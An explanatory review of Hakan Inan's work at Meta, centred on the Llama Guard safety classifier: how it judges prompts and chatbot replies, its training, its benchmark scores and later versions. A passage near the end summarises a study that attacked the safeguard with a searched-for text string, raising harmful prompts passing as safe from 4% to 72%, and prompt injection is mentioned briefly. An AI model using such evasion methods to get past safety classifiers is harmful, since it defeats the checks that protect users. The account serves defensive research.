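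On a set of real search queries, the larger version scored 72.3 for overlap with human-written answers, compared with 69.8 for the best earlier model. Because an answer can share many words with the right one and still be false, the team added two tests that used a separate model to judge whether one text follows from another. About 97% of the answers followed from at least one of the passages, but only 48% both followed from the human answer and implied it.

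Most answers had support in the text, but many were incomplete, added something unnecessary or used the wrong information. A smaller version of the model matched the human answer 46% of the time when given ten passages and 65% when given only the right one, so much of the difficulty was in choosing the passage. Some answers were made up, such as one that placed an Arizona city in Florida.

The team compared the automatic tests with human judgements on 100 answers. The first test matched the human judgements on 90% of the answers and the second on 94%. Peshterliev and colleagues do not report using the model in a product. The model took an average of two seconds to write an answer, even on a data-centre graphics processor, which is a long wait in a spoken conversation.

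*Structured Summarization* (Inan, Rungta and Mehdad, 2022) is the clearest case of Inan leading a project at Meta before Llama Guard. Inan is the first of three authors, and the order is not fully alphabetical. The three wanted to divide a long document or meeting transcript into titled sections. Earlier systems usually treated dividing the text and writing the titles as separate tasks, often with special components for each.

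Inan and colleagues had one network divide a document into sections and title them by writing a single string of text. They numbered the sentences, and the network wrote the number of each section's last sentence, followed by the section's title. On Wikipedia articles, when the network wrote only the numbers, it wrongly joined or separated 15.8% of pairs of sentences a fixed distance apart. Writing the titles as well apparently helped it find the sections, lowering the error to 15.0%, slightly better than the previous best of 15.95%.

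The gain was larger on meeting transcripts, which had only 157 training examples. A network trained on these alone had an error of 44.4%, worse than the previous best of 38.0%. Training it on Wikipedia first cut the error to 32.8%. But a more conventional network that only marked the boundaries reached 33% when it was also trained on Wikipedia first. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the Wikipedia training, not from generating titles and boundaries together.

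The authors hoped the method would be useful in products but did not report a deployment. In a short ethics statement, they warned that any generative AI can produce harmful, misleading or offensive content and that people should consider this before using it.

Speech recognition on a wearable device also needs a small model that uses little memory and computing power. In *Attention or Convolution*, Jeon, Yeh and colleagues (2023) compared designs for the main part of such a model. Some recent designs combined self-attention, which relates each moment of a recording to other moments, with convolution, which detects patterns in short stretches of sound. The team tested whether a more efficient form of self-attention could work without convolution.

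At full precision, the attention-only model was about as efficient as the mixed designs. The team then reduced most of the numbers in each model to a single bit. After this, the attention-only model made errors on 19.3% of words, compared with 20.5% for one of the mixed designs, and beat that design on seven of the ten speech tasks. Jeon and colleagues suspected that errors build up when data passes between different kinds of compressed components, but they did not test this directly.

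The attention-only version needed 12 MB of storage, 93.4% less than the original uncompressed model's 184 MB. But it got about one word in five wrong, compared with 6.9%, or about one in fifteen, for the original. That increase would be hard to accept in dictation. Inan was third of seven authors, and the first author, Sungho Jeon, did the work as an intern at Meta.

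## Llama Guard: Inan's part, the tests and the views it states

Before Llama Guard, Inan worked on Llama 2, the model family it came from. *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) divides its team into leaders, core contributors and contributors. It lists Inan, Brian Fuller, Madian Khabsa and Rashi Rungta as contributors and Yuning Mao as a core contributor. The list doesn't give individual tasks, so Inan's part in Llama 2 is unknown.

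All five went on to write *Llama Guard* with Kartikeya Upasani, Jianfeng Chi, Krithika Iyer, Michael Tontchev, Qing Hu and Davide Testuggine. Meta's page for the paper is dated 7 December 2023. Inan is the corresponding author, and Rungta had worked with Inan the longest, since at least 2022. The paper doesn't say who did what, so its design and opinions can only be attributed to the whole group.

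### How Llama Guard judges a conversation

In 2023, companies could screen a chatbot's conversations with tools made for moderating online content, such as OpenAI's moderation API or Google's Perspective API. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) considered these tools a poor fit because they treated a user's messages and a chatbot's the same way, each enforced one fixed policy, and customers couldn't retrain them. The tools also ran on small models, which limited their abilities.

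Inan and colleagues call their alternative an input-output safeguard. They made it by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, to keep running costs low. The model's input has four parts:

1. a safety taxonomy, which is a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions
2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's
3. the conversation
4. the format for the answer

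Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the categories the text violates. The verdict is a single token, so the probability the model gives to "unsafe" can serve as a score. A cautious company might block everything that scores above 0.3, while a more permissive one might block only what scores above 0.8.

Inan's earlier team at Facebook could check a reply against a tree of what it should contain. Open-ended conversations have no such tree, so Llama Guard's standard comes from a taxonomy of six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning, which covers crimes that don't fit elsewhere, such as theft and arson. Some rules are strict. If a person hints at self-harm, a reply without links to health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive.

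In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is innocent, so prompt classification, which judges the user's message, should give "safe". The reply encourages theft, so response classification, which judges the chatbot's message, should give "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning. A single label for the whole exchange would mark either the user's question as unsafe or the chatbot's suggestion as safe. The labels are reversed when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Llama Guard uses one model for both tasks, changing only the wording of the instruction.

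### Teaching the model to follow the list

To build the training data, Inan and colleagues took only the opening messages of conversations in an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which normally probes models for weaknesses, then labelled every prompt and reply. The researchers kept a quarter of the resulting 13,997 pairs for testing, which left about 10,500 for training.

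Criminal planning accounts for 3,915 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts and self-harm for only 89. A quarter of the prompts was used for testing, so the self-harm score is based on about two dozen prompts and is not very precise.

A model trained on one fixed taxonomy might memorise it. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues varied the list of categories between training examples. Sometimes they removed categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. At other times they removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". In the tiger example, the reply is unsafe if criminal planning is on the list and safe if that category is removed.

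The second change matters more, because with the first alone a model could ignore the list and still choose correctly between "safe" and "unsafe" every time. Inan and colleagues also shuffled the category numbers so the model couldn't learn that, say, the third category always means criminal planning.

### Test results

The paper's main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more unsafe items but usually adds false alarms. AUPRC combines the results at every threshold into one number, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing scores about the share of unsafe items in the data, which is roughly 0.48 for the paper's own prompts.

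| Test data | Llama Guard | OpenAI's tool | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Authors' chatbot replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's prompts | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat prompts | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on the paper's own data is the least informative result, because the labels follow the policy Llama Guard was trained on. OpenAI's tool had no category for drugs or illegal weapons, so it was bound to miss many items that Meta's annotators marked as unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, 87.4% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe by Meta's labels, compared with 88.0% for Llama Guard. But it caught only 25% of the unsafe prompts, and fewer than 1% of those about drugs, while Llama Guard caught 86% overall.

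GPT-4 is a better comparison, because the researchers could prompt it much as they prompted Llama Guard. It caught 95% of the unsafe prompts but raised more false alarms than Llama Guard. Its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 0.816, compared with 0.872 for Llama Guard. This suggests the fine-tuning helped, though Llama Guard still had the advantage of training on labels from the same annotators.

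OpenAI's dataset of 1,680 prompts favors OpenAI's own tool. Llama Guard scored 0.837 on it with its own taxonomy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in its input. When the input also included two to four examples per category, it scored 0.872 and overtook OpenAI's tool. The paper presents this as evidence that the model adapts to a new policy, but the model achieved most of that score before any adaptation.

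ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 items from real conversations with chatbots, is the fairest of the tests because none of the three tools was trained on it. Llama Guard leads by 0.038 on this test. The paper gives no margin of error for any of these scores.

Inan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat's training data. With 20% of the data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. This may be the paper's most useful result for a company with its own policy and few labelled examples.

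Both public datasets test only how well a model classifies prompts. All the evidence on classifying chatbot replies therefore comes from the authors' own data, even though this was one of the paper's main novelties.

### The positions in the paper

Inan and colleagues take three positions on how safeguards should work. The first is that a safeguard should adapt to different policies, because companies set different limits on content and no standard taxonomy exists. They offer their own six categories as a sample. Their experiments partly support this position, but *TRACE* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of reasoning models, lists Llama Guard 1 through 4 as not supporting custom categories. That seems too harsh on the first version, which did somewhat better when given OpenAI's list of categories.

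Meta may also have changed the training. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes removing categories that an example does not violate, but doesn't mention removing violated ones and changing the label. If the training omitted that step, it did less to teach the model to follow a shortened list.

The second position is that judging prompts and judging responses are distinct tasks, since users mostly ask for help and chatbots mostly provide it. The paper has no experiment comparing separate instructions with a single one. Chi and colleagues provided better evidence a year later, when they attacked their own safeguard with a method that searches for a string of text that makes the model answer "safe". Adding such a string to harmful prompts raised the share that passed as safe from 4% to 72%. When the safeguard judged the chatbot's replies instead, tampering with the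 user's prompt raised the share only from 16% to 30%, so a product that checks replies as well as prompts is harder to fool.

The third position is that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, should be public. Inan and colleagues wanted researchers and companies to be able to use and retrain Llama Guard without depending on paid services. According to *Opir* (2026), a paper on a newer safety classifier, NVIDIA built its Aegis safeguard by fine-tuning Llama Guard on 13 risk categories.

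Releasing the weights also helps attackers, because the attack that Chi and colleagues used requires access to a model's internals. They regard their results as an upper bound on the danger, since a real attacker would also have to get past the chatbot's own safety training and usually wouldn't see the replies that the safeguard had blocked. The 2023 paper does not discuss this risk, but it does discuss the risk that someone could use Llama Guard as a chatbot and get unsafe text from it. Outside contractors tested for this and found no risks beyond those of the original Llama 2 model.

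The authors state other limits. All the fine-tuning data is in English, the training examples don't cover the whole policy, and the model can misjudge subjects where its knowledge is limited. They also warn, in one sentence, of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Willison (2023), a software developer, in *8th December 2023*, criticised the wider release, a set of safety tools called Purple Llama, for neglecting the problem. He found one mention of prompt injection, in Meta's guide to responsible use, and thought the guide described it wrongly.

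These are joint positions about product design. The acknowledgements thank Meta's legal, policy and communications staff, so the wording may also reflect the company's interests. Searches found no talk, interview or post by Inan, and no personal statement on wider AI risk or governance. The speakers in Meta's 2025 video about Llama Guard 3, *Open Approach to Trust & Safety*, were Zacharie Delpierre Coudert and Spencer Whitman.

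### Later versions and who made them

Meta has continued the series, but no source confirms that Inan worked on any later version.

| Version | Year | Base model | Parameters | Evidence on Inan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | First author |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | Credited to "Llama Team" |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Contributor to Llama 3 as a whole |
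| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 2024 | Llama 3.2 Vision | 11 billion | Not an author |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 2024 | Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Not an author |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | Model card names no authors |

The strongest hint concerns Llama Guard 3, which Meta introduced in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024). The paper lists Inan as a contributor, a label for people who worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project. Core contributors worked on it for at least two thirds. Inan may have worked on Llama Guard 3 or on something else, and may have left the project before the paper came out.

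At least two of Inan's original co-authors stayed with the series. Chi was a core contributor to Llama Guard 3 Vision, and Upasani was a senior one. Chi also worked on *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024), a version of the safeguard compressed to 440 MB so that it could run on an ordinary Android phone. dblp lists no later Llama Guard paper by Inan up to September 2024, but it also omits the Llama 3 paper. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists Inan and six others from the original team as contributors, but it is an unofficial compilation and doesn't establish whether Inan stayed with the series.

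The taxonomy grew with each generation. Llama Guard 2 has 11 categories, according to *R-Judge* (2024), a test of how well models recognise risks in the actions of AI agents. Llama Guard 2 beat the first version in that test, and the paper suggests that the longer list may be why, though the second version also had a newer base model. Llama Guard 3 Vision has 13 categories and can judge conversations about images. It follows the standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group, and uses the four-part input from Inan's paper.

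Llama Guard 4 came out on 29 April 2025, according to the model-hosting site Hugging Face (2025). It appears to be the newest version, since *TRACE* (August 2026) lists nothing later. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, in which each layer has one shared component and sixteen specialised ones, by keeping only the shared components. It can judge several images at once and covers 14 hazard categories, including abuse of tools that run code.

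Meta's model card for *Llama Guard 4 12B*, copied on Hugging Face, reports that the model caught 69% of unsafe English replies in Meta's own tests, four percentage points more than Llama Guard 3, with fewer false alarms. The card leaves out competitors because their policies differ too much for a direct comparison. The same objection applies to comparing the scores of 0.945 and 0.764 in the 2023 paper.

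### How Llama Guard 4 compares with its rivals

Outside tests are less favourable. *RealGuard* (2026) gives Llama Guard 4 an F1 score of 64.4% for judging responses, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 65.1% and well below the 77.9% of WildGuard, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama Guard 4 missed nearly half of the harmful responses. In *GLiGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 averages 82.5% for judging prompts, compared with 88.0% for WildGuard. Both papers promote their own rival safeguards, which is a reason to distrust the scores they report for those models, but this matters less for the comparison with WildGuard because neither group made it.

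The most independent comparison is *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who do not sell safeguards. They tested 33 systems, including Llama Guard 4, and wrote or collected 1,400 prompts to test how well the systems judge inputs. The best system on these prompts was Qwen3Guard, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, which caught 94.9% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. Llama Guard 4 was not in the leading group for judging either prompts or responses.

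Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised safeguards caught about as much harmful content as the best general-purpose models, and that the typical specialised one was about five times faster. General-purpose models were better at spotting jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's defences, but the researchers did not test Llama Guard 4 on those.

Differences in policy may explain part of Llama Guard 4's result. The test has 11 harm categories of its own, including harmful manipulation, which has no close match in Llama Guard 4's taxonomy. But the other specialised safeguards also ran in their usual formats, and several still caught more than 92% of the harmful prompts.
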